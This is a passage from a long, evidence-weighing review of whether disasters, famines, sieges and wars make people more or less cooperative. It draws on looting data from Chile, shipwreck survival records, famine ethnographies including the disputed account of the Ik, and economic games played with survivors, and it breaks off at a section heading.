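Police and FBI figures, however, show that reported burglaries were 4% higher than in the year before the storms. They spiked in the first four months and fell sharply in the next four. Louis-Charles and colleagues think people were taking what they needed to survive until aid arrived, but the timing alone cannot prove this.

Looting like that of 1989 did not happen again, despite the isolation and a long wait for help. One difference was that the governor called out the National Guard early and imposed a strict curfew, which many business owners credited with protecting their shops. This suggests that policing matters more than isolation, although the islands had changed in many other ways over 28 years. Soldiers may also prevent some theft even where officials have exaggerated the danger, which complicates the criticism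 of officials for "elite panic".

### Necessities and theft for gain

The best evidence on whether looters were trying to feed their families or to profit from the disruption comes from Chile. Sepúlveda and Ormeño compared 197 municipalities, some near the epicentre and some where the earthquake was weak. They asked each mayor's office whether people had looted a supermarket in the week after the earthquake, and obtained police figures for all burglaries of buildings other than homes. They reasoned that most supermarket goods are cheap but essential, while an ordinary burglar would look for things to sell. Supermarket looting should therefore have been more common where people had trouble buying food if hunger was the cause, or where there had already been more burglary if it was ordinary crime.

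Looters had attacked supermarkets in 9% of the municipalities. Each extra percentage point of poverty raised the probability of looting by about 0.6 points. Looting was also more likely in towns than in the countryside, where people live closer to farms and can grow some of their own food. The previous year's burglary rate made no difference.

Access to money also mattered. The earthquake struck the day before most workers were due to be paid, and a journalist reported that prices of flour and other groceries in the coastal city of Constitución had risen by up to 200%. Supermarket looting was 41 percentage points more likely where every branch of the state bank had closed. Sepúlveda and Ormeño think this figure is too large to be the effect of bank closures alone, and suspect that it includes the effect of power cuts, for which they had no data.

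The wider group of burglaries rose by 35% in the week after the earthquake compared with the weekly average of the year before. Past burglary reliably predicted them, but poverty and earthquake damage did not. Sepúlveda and Ormeño conclude that most supermarket looters were otherwise law-abiding people in temporary need, while the other burglaries were mostly ordinary crime.

Their data describe municipalities, not individuals, so they cannot show whether the people who looted shops lacked food. Supermarkets also sell more than necessities, and one news headline that García Hombrados cites described people carrying off everything from milk to plasma televisions. The researchers also had no good measure of how many police were on the streets. Closed banks and dark streets may have encouraged thieves as well as hungry families.

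The findings still support a constraint as the best explanation for much of the supermarket looting. A man with savings in a closed bank and no food in the house has a new reason to break into a shop. To distinguish him from a professional thief, an observer would need to know what he took, what he had at home and whether the bank was open.

A norm may also have changed, since many people apparently stopped treating supermarkets as off limits while still respecting their neighbours' houses. People usually looted the supermarkets in crowds and in broad daylight, as in Quarantelli's description of riots. In nine of the ten press accounts that Sepúlveda and Ormeño found, more than 40 people took part or the reporter called the group "massive". A person who would be ashamed to steal alone may feel differently when many others are doing it. But the looting of homes was very rare, according to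 the studies that García Hombrados reviews.

### Burglary in the years after the earthquake

García Hombrados studied crime in Chile after the looting ended. To avoid under-reporting, he used a yearly survey that asked more than 25,000 urban households whether they had been victims of crime, reported or not. Victims have less reason than offenders to hide a burglary.

He compared 16 municipalities close to the earthquake's source with 19 far away, from 2007 to 2013. Before the earthquake, 7.1% of households in the nearby municipalities and 4.7% in the distant ones had suffered a home burglary in the previous year, and the two rates had moved in parallel. He assumed they would have continued to do so without the earthquake, and attributed any divergence to it. By this estimate, the earthquake reduced home burglary by between 15% and 30%, depending on how he defined the affected area, and the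 reduction lasted through all four post-earthquake years he studied. Police records also showed a fall, and he found no systematic change in how likely victims in the affected regions were to report crimes.

The most likely reason is that neighbours had organised. After the earthquake, households in the affected municipalities were more likely to share telephone numbers with neighbours and set up community alarms, and more people joined local associations. García Hombrados found no support for several other explanations, including more police, more arrests, and jobs created by rebuilding. Burglary fell more than twice as much in affected municipalities where community measures had increased as in those where they had not, though this difference could be due to chance.

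On this account, burglars stole less because stealing had become harder, which is a change in their constraints. Their neighbours may have changed more, but partly out of fear. In Biobío, the region around Concepción, 37% of the people affected by the earthquake organised collectively, and the main reason they gave was security. Some neighbours were therefore cooperating against other people. This resembles parochialism, but a survey that measured only whether neighbours had worked together would have recorded it as solidarity.

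### Survival at sea

Scarcity can be more extreme in a shipwreck than in any of these disasters. The Titanic had lifeboat places for only about half the people on board. Passenger and crew lists usually record sex and often age, which researchers can use to study who survived. Much of the time, they are testing whether people followed the norm of "women and children first".

The Titanic hit an iceberg in April 1912 and took two hours and forty minutes to sink. About three-quarters of the women, half of the children and a fifth of the men survived. When a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania in May 1915, the ship sank in 18 minutes. Women on board had no comparable advantage, and people aged 16 to 35 were the most likely to survive.

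Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, attribute the difference to time. They argue that the impulse to flee dominates at first and that social norms take longer to reassert themselves. If they are right, the same people might push past a stranger in the first minutes and give up a seat an hour later, even though their values haven't changed.

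Two ships are too few to establish this, and they differed in more than how long they took to sink. The Lusitania leaned so heavily to one side that the crew successfully launched only six of its 48 lifeboats, which left few seats for anyone to give up. Many passengers ended up in the water, where youth and strength would have helped them even if everybody had behaved generously.

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, collected records of 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. Women were less likely than men to survive in 11 of the wrecks, and clearly more likely in only two, the Titanic and the British troopship Birkenhead. In the main sample, which left out the Titanic and the Lusitania because others had already studied them, the survival rates were:

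| Group | Share who survived |
|---|---|
| Crew | 61% |
| Captains | 44% |
| Male passengers | 37% |
| Women | 27% |
| Children | 15% |

Elinder and Erixson also found no relation between how long a ship took to sink and women's survival rate relative to men's. This counts against Frey and colleagues' explanation, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 18 wrecks. Elinder and Erixson concluded that "every man for himself" best describes behaviour in these disasters.

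The survival rates support the narrower conclusion that the norm usually failed to protect women and children, but they do not show that men broke it. In many wrecks, people had to climb steep stairways, hold on to wreckage or swim in cold water, and men had an advantage in strength. Nineteenth-century women often wore long, heavy skirts, and few had learned to swim. Small children had little chance without help. The records list a father and daughter who drowned as he carried her up from the cabins as two deaths, the same as a man and a girl who never met.

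The crew's high survival rate is similarly ambiguous. Sailors knew the way to the boats, had trained for emergencies and were often already on deck. Some also had to board the lifeboats to row them. These factors could explain much of the gap between crew and passenger survival even if no sailor took a passenger's place, though the records cannot rule out that many did. Passengers' positions on the ship also mattered. The Titanic's third-class passengers had farther to go to reach the boats than first-class passengers, and fewer of them survived.

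Elinder and Erixson found that women's survival rate relative to men's was higher when the captain ordered women and children to go first. This suggests that the norm depended heavily on enforcement, although captains did not give the order at random, and those who gave it may have had calmer seas or more disciplined crews.

On the Titanic, a man's chance of a lifeboat seat depended partly on which officer was loading the boats on his side of the ship. Second Officer Charles Lightoller, on the port side, took the captain's order to mean women and children only, and he lowered boats with empty seats while men stood nearby. First Officer William Murdoch, on the starboard side, let men board when no women were waiting.

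## Famines, sieges and long deprivation

The Titanic sank in less than three hours, but in a famine or a siege, people have to decide at every meal whom to feed, often for months, while they grow weaker themselves. The people whom sociologists found helping each other after tornadoes and floods seldom had to make such choices for so long. In famines, people have often shared more at first and much less later.

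### Dirks's three phases

The anthropologist Robert Dirks looked for a common pattern in *Social Responses during Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980). According to Public Anthropology's *Current Anthropology 1980*, a collection of article summaries, he cited close to 200 works and borrowed his model from physiology. Hans Selye had proposed that a body under stress goes through alarm, resistance and exhaustion, and Dirks argued that communities short of food do the same. Thomas, Paine and Brenton, in a review for the United Nations University, combined Dirks's phases with an earlier survey by Laughlin and Brady:

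| Phase | Food and work | Sharing | Leaders and unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | People work harder, search a wider area and start to stockpile | Sharing rises above its usual level, and people revive distant ties | People look to leaders for solutions, and most riots and rebellions happen now |
| Resistance | People avoid strenuous work and hide their stocks | Sharing narrows to close relatives and the household, the poor and elderly drop out, and theft increases | Communities change leaders, and unrest becomes disorganised |
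| Exhaustion | Individuals hoard, even within the household | Families divide food unequally, and some abandon children or old people | Leaders have little to distribute and lose their role |

If Dirks was right, a visitor who came in the first month and one who came in the tenth would give opposite accounts of the same village.

People can share with fewer people during scarcity without caring less about the others. *Does Scarcity Lead to Selfishness?* (Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk, 2021) describes how Maasai herders in East Africa form partnerships called *osotua*, in which each partner gives livestock to the other in times of need and expects no repayment. This works as insurance as long as misfortune strikes different people at different times. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, droughts and epidemics ruined nearly everyone at once, a period the Maasai call "the wiping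 out". People starved, fought each other and stopped helping, but the partnerships returned when conditions improved.

Dirks's evidence was thinner than his long list of references suggests. He recorded which of the three phases applied in each ethnography he reviewed, and he acknowledged that data on the same community before, during and after a famine are hard to get because nobody knows when one will come. The full sequence is therefore probably a composite of many partial accounts. Other anthropologists objected that he had neglected cultural differences, such as traditions of communal fasting, and the question of who controls the food. Dirks replied that he had wanted a general model and that better analysis would need better data.

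The question of control matters because hunger seldom affects a whole community equally. Thomas and colleagues describe Michael Watts's research on Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria. Poor families first ate famine foods and borrowed grain from relatives, then sold their labour and livestock, and finally sold their land and left. Richer farmers bought the animals and land cheaply. A model that assumes everyone in the community is under the same stress leaves out the neighbours who are not hungry and who profit. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people generally starve because prices put food out of their reach, not because the food has disappeared, so there may be enough for everyone even during such a famine.

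Some famines do not reach the last phase. When hurricanes caused a famine on the Pacific island of Tikopia in the early 1950s, the anthropologist Raymond Firth saw theft increase and sharing between related households shrink, but families kept eating together. In the Somali famine of 2011, according to *Facing famine*, social connections were the most important factor in how well people survived, so many people must still have been getting help.

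The choice of cases may also favour the model. *The study of starvation and famine* quotes an encyclopedia entry that calls famine "like insanity, hard to define, yet easy enough to recognise". If observers recognise a famine partly by social breakdown, they may record only a bad year when a hungry community keeps sharing.

### The Ik of Uganda

The most famous account of a people without kindness is Colin Turnbull's *The Mountain People* (1972). Turnbull, an anthropologist, did fieldwork between 1964 and 1967 among the Ik, a small population in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. He called them "as unfriendly, uncharitable, inhospitable and generally mean as any people can be", and reported that relatives snatched food from each other and that mothers turned their children out at the age of three to fend for themselves.

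Turnbull blamed the loss of the Ik's hunting grounds in the Kidepo Valley, which became a national park where they could no longer hunt or gather. He argued that small bands of hunters need generosity to survive, but that it led to ruin in the Ik's new situation. He concluded that kindness and honesty are not basic human qualities and may be "luxuries we can afford in times of plenty".

He made two claims that are easy to confuse: that people in general stop being kind under extreme want, and that the Ik had developed a selfish culture, which they would pass on. He believed the second claim strongly enough to recommend that the authorities round up the Ik in groups of about ten, without regard to kinship, and scatter them across Uganda so that the culture would die out.

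The book reached a large audience. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, and in 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins cited the selfishness of the Ik as an example of how much human cultures differ. Reviewers and colleagues were less convinced. Crapanzano (1973) wrote that Turnbull had turned the Ik into figures in an allegory of modern man, and the anthropologist Fredrik Barth called him to account in *On responsibility and humanity* (1974).

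Turnbull had also published a very different account of the same people. A programme from Bitef (1976), the Belgrade theatre festival, quotes an earlier chapter in which he called the Ik "a great family people" who helped each other because they liked to. He described them singing and laughing at planting time, and wandering off to see whether a neighbour needed help. Turnbull later wrote in a footnote that he might never have seen this side of the Ik if he had arrived after the famine had truly set in. He believed both accounts were accurate.

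The famine Turnbull mentioned followed a drought in 1965 and 1966 and killed several children and old people he knew. When he first arrived, a senior man named Atum had warned him that the Ik were very hungry and many were dying. Turnbull wrote that this was probably one of the few true statements Atum ever made, and that he "never even considered believing it".

The linguist Bernd Heine worked among the Ik for two months in 1983 and thought he might be "dealing with an entirely different people". He later listed what he thought had gone wrong in Turnbull's study (Heine, 1985). Turnbull did most of his research at Pirre, a settlement where the Ik were at times a minority, and some of his informants on Ik customs belonged to another people, the Diding'a. He took the Ik for traditional hunters, although there is evidence that farming had always been one of their main activities, and he left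 out major features of their social life. Heine concluded that Turnbull had projected his own feelings onto the people he studied. Heine's visit was short and mainly meant for studying the language, but it came only two years after another famine and a cholera epidemic. If the Ik were friendly by then, any breakdown in those years had not lasted long.

The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend spent all of 2016 and parts of the next two years among the Ik. According to Scientific American's *Is a More Generous Society Possible?*, she went there looking for a counterexample to generous cultures, so she had no obvious motive to find kindness. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) reports that households shared food, water, beer, clothing and money all year round. The Ik have a common saying that it is good to share. The community had permanently taken in a widow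 and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik. The Ik also said they share more in the yearly hunger season, though the researchers did not measure this. One man explained that a person who keeps a full granary to himself will still run out, and then nobody will help him.

The researchers also ran dictator games, giving each of 120 adults 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage, to divide with an anonymous member of the community. Thirty people played the plain game. Another thirty were told that the recipient was in need, and thirty first answered questions about earth spirits that many Ik believe punish people who refuse to share. The last thirty answered the questions and were also told that the recipient was in need. The team then compared the results with earlier studies and calculated the range in which a new study's average should fall.

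| Games | Average share given | Expected range for a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Ik, plain game | 23.3% | |
| 17 comparable studies in other societies | 35.4% | 18.9% to 51.9% |
| Ik, all four versions | About 30% | |
| Large collection of mostly Western studies | 27.7% | 9.7% to 46.0% |

These results show that the Ik are not unusually selfish, but not that they are unusually generous. In the plain game, the Ik gave about a third less than the average of the comparable studies, and the expected ranges are so wide that even a fairly stingy group would fall inside them. Across all four versions, the most common gift was nothing. Only the players who heard about both need and the spirits gave clearly more than those in the plain game. Townsend and colleagues point out that the Ik have little cash and associate it with trade, while they associate food and housing with sharing. The games may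 therefore underestimate how much the Ik share in daily life.

This evidence is strong enough to reject Turnbull's claim about culture. He watched people in a severe famine and mistook their behaviour for a custom. Townsend and colleagues compare this to the Irish famine of the 1840s, when some people ate human flesh, though nobody concludes from this that Irish culture is cannibalistic.

A weaker form of his other claim, about people in general, could still be true. Nobody ran games with the Ik in 1966, and Townsend and colleagues accept that he may have described much of what he saw correctly. The community also recovered, but the individuals who lived through the famine may not have. The average player was 34 and born long after it. The games therefore cannot show whether the parents who withheld food in 1966 still cared about their neighbours, or stopped caring and later raised children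 who cared.

### Starvation without competition

Townsend and colleagues think starving people lose the physical capacity to cooperate. This is hard to test in a real famine, because people are not only weak but also compete for food, fear for their children and often face violence. An experiment at the University of Minnesota removed most of these other pressures.

In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues studied 36 conscientious objectors to learn how to feed starving civilians after the Second World War. According to Maze, a University of St Andrews publication, they fed the men about 3,200 calories a day for three months, then about 1,500 a day for six months, and then spent three months restoring their diet. *They starved so that others be better fed* (Kalm and Semba, 2005) reports that most of the men lost more than 25% of their weight and that many became anaemic,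 weak, apathetic and irritable.

The men had been sociable at the start, but they also became withdrawn, joked less and spent more and more time alone, according to the InsideOut Institute (2022), an Australian centre for research on eating disorders. They were reluctant to make plans, take decisions or join group activities. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk also report quarrelling, an obsession with food and irrational hatred of others.

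These men had no families to feed on their rations and no reason to fear that a neighbour would rob them. Hunger alone can therefore make people less sociable, even when they gain nothing by it. But the experiment did not measure whether the men became less willing to make sacrifices for others, and it had no comparison group that spent a year in the same laboratory on a full diet. The men had also volunteered to go hungry so that relief workers could help strangers, and those who snapped at their friends were still taking part in that effort.

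Short fasts are weak evidence about the effects of chronic hunger. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*, which reports studies mostly of German students, explicitly excludes chronic hunger from its scope.

### The siege of Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut off most of Leningrad's supplies from September 1941 to January 1944. Roughly 800,000 civilians died, most of them from hunger and cold in the first winter. At the lowest point, the daily ration for anyone who was not a manual worker was 125 grams of bread, much of it filler.

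Soviet authorities kept the police files on the siege of Leningrad secret for decades. The files record thefts, murders for ration cards and, by the end of 1942, about 2,000 arrests for cannibalism. A military prosecutor's report from February 1942 counted 886 people arrested for cannibalism. Like the families who looted supermarkets in Chile, most had no criminal past, and only 18 had previous convictions. But the 2,000 people arrested were fewer than one in a thousand of the city's residents at the start of the siege.

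Leningraders also helped each other. Brigades from the Communist youth organisation brought water, firewood and bread to the flats of people too weak to stand, and took orphans to children's homes. The party organised these brigades, so they are better evidence of discipline and remaining strength than of spontaneous kindness. The historian Sergey Yarov, who studied diaries and letters for *Leningrad 1941–42*, found that people often judged themselves by their pre-war standards even while they broke them. Someone who writes in her diary that she is ashamed of eating her sister's bread still cares about her sister to some extent.

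The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who had seen the Russian famine of 1921, had a theory that would fit both the murders and the brigades. In *Man and Society in Calamity* (1942), he argued that calamity makes some people more brutal and selfish and others more devoted and self-sacrificing, leaving fewer in the middle. He thought the worst acts were uncommon, and estimated that well under 1% of starving people turn to cannibalism.

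An average can hide the change Sorokin described. Suppose four neighbours each give away two loaves a month. After the harvest fails, two give nothing and two give four loaves each. The average gift is still two loaves, although all four neighbours have changed how much they give.

Evidence from Leningrad is a poor test of his theory, because police files preserve the worst acts and commemorative accounts preserve the best. A woman who queued for her bread, ate it and neither robbed nor rescued anyone was unlikely to appear in either. These records would therefore make people seem to have moved to the extremes even if most of them had stayed in the middle. A proper test would need to follow the same people from before a calamity until after it.

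### Sudan and Gaza

Solidarity can also last through a long famine. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, besieged the city of El Fasher for more than 500 days before it fell in October 2025. In the World Peace Foundation's *Gendered Suffering in Famine*, the nutrition researcher Merry Fitzpatrick writes that people there apparently kept supporting each other and making sacrifices throughout. She thinks social support lasted because residents constantly had to resist the besiegers together. This resembles the common fate that Drury and colleagues described after the London bombings, but it lasted over a year. It may also involve parochialism, since the residents were united against an enemy.

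Elsewhere in Sudan, volunteers in neighbourhood groups called emergency response rooms ran communal kitchens. BBC News reported in February 2025 that more than 1,100 of these kitchens, almost 80%, had closed after the United States froze its foreign aid. The volunteers had lost the money to buy food, but someone who knew only how many meals they served would have concluded that their generosity had collapsed within weeks.

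Medical data from Gaza provide some of the clearest evidence of sacrifice. Fitzpatrick reports that malnutrition among young children in 2025 rose more slowly than experts had expected given the food shortage and poor sanitation. Malnutrition among pregnant and breastfeeding women, meanwhile, tripled between March and July. The rate among children climbed steeply only after more than 40% of women of childbearing age were malnourished. This was probably because mothers were giving their own food to their children, as many said they were.

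Medical staff had urged these mothers to feed themselves first, so fear of other people's disapproval is an unlikely motive. Fitzpatrick makes a similar argument about men who risked their lives to fetch food from distribution sites run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, came home with nothing and refused to go again. Their families understood, but the men still felt ashamed. She takes this guilt as a sign that people held the norm as a value of their own. But Dirks expected care for one's own children to last longer than any other tie, so it provides little evidence of how people treated strangers.

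The seizure of aid is harder to interpret. United Nations figures for late May to early August 2025 list nearly nine in ten of the UN's aid lorries in Gaza as intercepted before they reached their destination. The figures don't separate crowds of hungry people who unloaded the lorries peacefully from armed men who took the cargo by force. UN officials reported that interceptions fell sharply after the ceasefire of October 2025. More food was entering Gaza by then, which suggests that hunger had caused many of the interceptions, though the roads were also safer.

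### Who leaves a record

Interviews after earthquakes and floods probably make survivors look better than they were, while famine memoirs may make people look worse. According to Fitzpatrick, the memoirs are full of guilt and accusations about people who took what they needed at somebody else's expense. The bias would arise because only survivors write memoirs, and people who gave away too much of their food were more likely to die.

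Outsiders can also mistake extreme weakness for indifference. Thomas and colleagues describe how starving people cut out unnecessary movement and adopt postures that save energy. A man who sits still while his neighbour struggles to lift a bucket may be unable to stand up. Turnbull had his own supplies, so he was in a poor position to tell weakness from indifference.

Violence also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since most modern famines happen during wars. In Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, hunger accounted for only 37% of deaths among people aged 5 to 49 between 2021 and 2023. A family there that turned away a stranger may have had food to spare but been afraid of the stranger.

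## Games and surveys with people who lived through disasters and wars

A woman who turns a stranger away in wartime may be short of food, afraid or indifferent, and memoirs and police files rarely show which. Over the past two decades, economists and psychologists have tried to separate such explanations by having survivors of wars, cyclones and tsunamis play games for money. Every player faces the same rules and sums, so if the people who suffered most share more than their neighbours, the reason must lie in the players rather than the game. It could be a changed concern for others, a changed belief, a habit, a different need for cash, or a trait they had all along.

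Other researchers use standard survey questions, which can reach tens of thousands of people, although respondents give up nothing by answering generously. The two methods often produce different results. Most studies that use games after wars find that people who suffered are more generous, while most large surveys after natural disasters find that generosity falls temporarily.

### How the comparisons work

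Most of these studies compare people who suffered heavily with people who suffered less. The comparison is fair only if the violence or damage struck more or less at random. Rebels may have attacked a village's leading families, who ran its committees before the war and still run them. The least cooperative people may also have died or never come home. In either case, the worst-hit survivors would look unusually public-spirited even if the war had not changed anyone.

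*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual precautions. Researchers compare people within the same village, adjust for wealth and standing before the war, and look separately at people whom attackers had little reason to single out, such as those who were young children at the time. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in northern Uganda, forced tens of thousands of young people into its ranks over 20 years. Blattman used the pattern of its raids as nearly random variation in who was taken. He sampled people who had lived there before the war, tracked down the survivors and tried to account for the dead. About five years after their return, the former conscripts voted more and were more often community leaders than other young men.

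Testing the same people before and after a disaster keeps fixed differences between people from affecting the comparison. Such studies are rare because researchers must have happened to run their games in the affected place beforehand. They also can't separate the effects of the disaster from those of anything else that happened between the tests. Bauer and colleagues raise this problem with a study of elderly Israelis, who became more willing to punish uncooperative players and reward cooperative ones during the 2006 war with Hezbollah.

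Researchers cannot randomly choose who lives through a disaster, so Conzo (2017), in *Natural Disasters and Social Preferences*, randomly varied whether people in Sri Lanka watched a video about the 2004 tsunami before or after playing a trust game. Senders who watched it first needed less in return to avoid feeling cheated, and receivers who watched it first more often returned enough. This design isolates the effect of remembering a tsunami, but losing a house to one could have a different effect.

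### Generosity after war

Bauer and colleagues found 23 papers on violence and social behaviour and reanalysed the data from 16 of them, all on war. They measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how widely people differ. If generosity follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 means that the average person exposed to violence is more generous than about 60% of those who were not exposed. With an effect of 0.08, the figure is only about 53%.

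| Outcome | Effect of exposure to war violence | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All measures combined | 0.08 | 17 |
| Community leadership and participation | 0.17 | 8 |
| Membership of local groups | 0.12 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour in games | 0.18 | 15 |
| Games with members of one's own group | About 0.25 | 12 |
| Games with outsiders | 0.04 | 4 |
| Trust | −0.04 | 9 |
| Voting | −0.01 | 10 |

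These figures allow the effect to differ from war to war. The combined effect is clearly above zero, as are the effects in games overall and in games with the player's own group. The effects on leadership and membership are borderline, and the other three could easily be due to chance.

Some of the richest evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. In a survey of more than 10,000 households, 44% of respondents reported that someone in their household had died in the conflict. People from households that had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings, and they also did more unpaid work such as clearing roads. But attending meetings could be a kind of insurance, since people who have lost their house and savings need more informal help from their neighbours and so have good reason to stay on good terms with them.

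Anonymous games are meant to remove that motive. Eight years after the war, researchers in the north-west of the country asked villagers to divide money between themselves and an unnamed person. When the other person came from the same village, people who had directly experienced violence were 23 percentage points less likely to choose selfishly than people who had not. When the other person came from a distant village, experience of violence made no comparable difference. Likewise, six months after the 2008 war with Russia, the worst-affected children in Georgia were more generous to their classmates but not to outsiders.

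The gain in generosity therefore seems to be largely confined to the in-group, although only four estimates cover behaviour towards outsiders. This parochialism need not involve hostility, since on average people exposed to violence treated outsiders about as well as other people did. For the villagers, the outsiders were strangers from far away, and nothing suggests they had been enemies. However, a study of young street footballers in Sierra Leone hints at hostility. Players who had experienced more intense violence gave more to their teammates in a dictator game but no more to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards during matches.

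Bauer and colleagues also found no sign that the effects shrink with the years since the war, and in Sierra Leone and Uganda they were strongest among people who had been children or adolescents at the time. A passing emotion is therefore an unlikely cause. War may instead lastingly change people's social preferences, or it may make them follow local norms more strictly, whatever those norms require. If the second explanation is right, villagers who share more should also attend more religious rituals and be harsher to people who break sexual taboos. Few of the 16 papers tested one explanation against another.

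War may not be necessary for these effects either. A study of crime victims in 70 countries found that crime affected community participation at least as much as war does. The theory that humans evolved to unite against rival groups doesn't easily explain this, since much crime has nothing to do with rival groups.

### Games after natural disasters

In *Public Goods in the Field*, Whitt and Wilson (2007) ran games with 352 Hurricane Katrina evacuees in six Houston shelters between 10 and 19 September 2005, about two to three weeks after the storm reached the coast. According to Good Authority's *In the five years since the Hurricane, what has political science taught*, each evacuee in the public goods game could divide $10 between themselves and the group, and the researchers doubled the group's money and shared it out equally. In a group of five, a player who put in a dollar would get back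 only 40 cents. Evacuees still contributed almost 40% of their money.

People who had just lost their homes were still willing to risk money by putting it in a shared pot. We can't tell whether they had become more cooperative, because nobody had tested them before the storm. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that cooperation disappears within days of losing food and electricity.

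For *Trust, Risk, and Time Preferences After a Natural Disaster*, Cassar, Healy and von Kessler (2017) ran experiments in rural Thailand several years after the 2004 tsunami. They used survey answers and maps to work out how badly it had affected each person and community. Where the tsunami had done more harm, people behaved substantially more prosocially, and they were also more averse to risk and less patient.

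The findings on patience conflict, so the other results should be read with caution. *Catastrophes and time preference* (2015) studied wage workers in Sri Lanka after the same tsunami and found that exposure had made them more patient. The study tested whether migration or changes in the local economy could explain this and concluded that time preferences themselves had changed. If the same tsunami can make Thai villagers less patient and Sri Lankan workers more patient, disasters probably don't affect preferences the same way everywhere.

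#### Cyclone Pam

The most informative disaster study is Vardy and Atkinson's *Property Damage and Exposure to Other People in Distress*, in which the same 164 people in Vanuatu played four versions of the dictator game before and after Cyclone Pam in 2015. After the cyclone, players were generally less generous, both to their own group and to outsiders. They also favored their own group more when dividing money between groups.

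Two opposite effects were not visible in the average. People who had suffered more property damage gave less, while those who had seen more of other people's distress gave more, including to outsiders.

A constraint could explain much of the first effect. A man who has lost his roof needs money more urgently than he did a year earlier, so he may keep it even if he cares about his neighbours as much as before. The second effect is harder to explain this way, since seeing an injured neighbour does not make anybody richer. Seeing the injury may have changed what people believed about others' needs, or it may have made them care more. The recipients were anonymous, so players were less likely to have believed that a particular recipient was in need, but they could still have assumed that everyone around them had lost something.

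The two experiences often occur together, because a cyclone that flattens someone's house usually flattens the neighbor's too. A study that records only whether a storm hit someone's village can't separate the two, so its result will depend on how much of each the villagers went through.

#### New Year's cards in Japan

Sawada, Ashida and Iwasaki (2023), in *Heterogenous effects of the Great East Japan earthquake on prosociality of people*, used an everyday measure, the number of New Year's cards people sent. Japanese people sent about 30 each for 2016. The cards bring the sender no immediate reward and have to be posted at least a week early. The researchers asked residents of two communities how many they had sent for 2016, almost five years after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. They surveyed people aged 65 and over in the city of Iwanuma, and people of all ages from Futaba, a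 town that the authorities had evacuated because of the damaged nuclear power plant nearby. They measured loss by the grade of damage that local officials had certified for each home.

People with worse damage sent fewer cards if they were older and more if they were younger. Sawada and colleagues explain this with two motives. The first is altruism, which damage should reduce at every age because it is less satisfying to people who have suffered losses. The second is the wish to maintain useful relationships. People who have lost a house depend more on colleagues and friends, and younger people have decades in which to benefit from those relationships, so they have more reason to maintain them than retired people do.

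If they are right, the same disaster made one group look kinder and the other less kind because they could expect different things in return, and neither group would have needed new values. However, the researchers had no count of cards from before the earthquake, and adjusted instead for how much people had trusted others beforehand. In Futaba, people had to recall their earlier trust years later, and only about 17% of those asked to take part replied. Cards also go to people the sender already knows, so they are weak evidence of concern for strangers. The older residents of Iwanuma were also asked how they would divide a hypothetical 5,000 yen with an anonymous person from their community, and they offered about 29% on average.

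#### Before and during COVID-19

*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) compares two runs of one experiment in Spain, the first with 286 people recruited in 2018 and the second with 293 others from the same population in June 2020. Each day for 28 days, players received 100 points and joined a new group of six. If the group contributed at least 300 points, everyone kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they faced either a 60% or a 90% chance of losing everything.

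If all six players contribute 50 points, each keeps 50 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps on average only 40 points at the lower risk and 10 at the higher. But players may be tempted to contribute little and hope the other five make up the difference, so success depends on what they expect of each other. Vriens and colleagues asked players every day how much they thought others would contribute and how much they thought others believed one should contribute.

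The researchers had predicted that the pandemic would increase cooperation and strengthen norms. Contributions, the groups' success rate and people's views of how much one ought to give all stayed about the same. Norms were slightly stronger, in that players' beliefs about them agreed more closely and were more accurate. The pandemic thus had little influence on how people played, whereas raising the risk within the game had increased cooperation in 2018.

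This is some of the better evidence for stability, because the rules and incentives were identical in both years. But June 2020 was early in the pandemic, and Spain was no longer in full lockdown. People who signed up for a month-long online experiment may also have had less to fear from the disease or the recession.

### Surveys of many countries, and of one

In *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences*, Constantino, d’Adda and colleagues (2024) used data from 64 countries on six economic preferences, with measures that earlier researchers had checked against experiments. People who had recently experienced a natural disaster were on average less prosocial, less patient and more averse to risk. They also trusted others less and were less inclined to retaliate when treated badly, which would weaken norm enforcement.

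The effects were strongest in countries with few resources and weak safety nets, in cultures with loose norms and little cohesion, and after disasters that are hard to prepare for. The first pattern suggests a constraint, since a family that expects no relief payment has more reason to hold on to what it has. Greater exposure over a lifetime may instead increase trust and willingness to return a kindness. But people who live through many disasters tend to live in places such as coasts and earthquake zones, which may differ in other ways.

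Walsh, Kustov and Flores Martinez (2025), in *Collective Shocks and Social Preferences*, compared regions within countries around the world to study the effects of natural disasters, armed conflict and economic downturns. In their preliminary analysis, natural disasters reduced some social preferences in the short term, but these later returned to their earlier level. Neither armed conflict nor economic downturns had a systematic effect.

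The result for downturns counts against the idea that scarcity steadily erodes concern for others. But it is based on regional averages, and most people keep their jobs in a recession, so a large change among those who lost theirs could leave the average almost unchanged.

The same point helps to reconcile the result for armed conflict with the games played after wars. Bauer and colleagues compare victims with their less affected neighbours, and they acknowledge that this comparison cannot measure a war's effect on a whole society. If a tenth of a region's people were victims and each became 0.08 standard deviations more prosocial, the regional average would rise by only 0.008, which no survey could detect. Much of the increase also benefits the victims' own groups, which a general question about generosity might miss.

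#### Farmers in Guatemala

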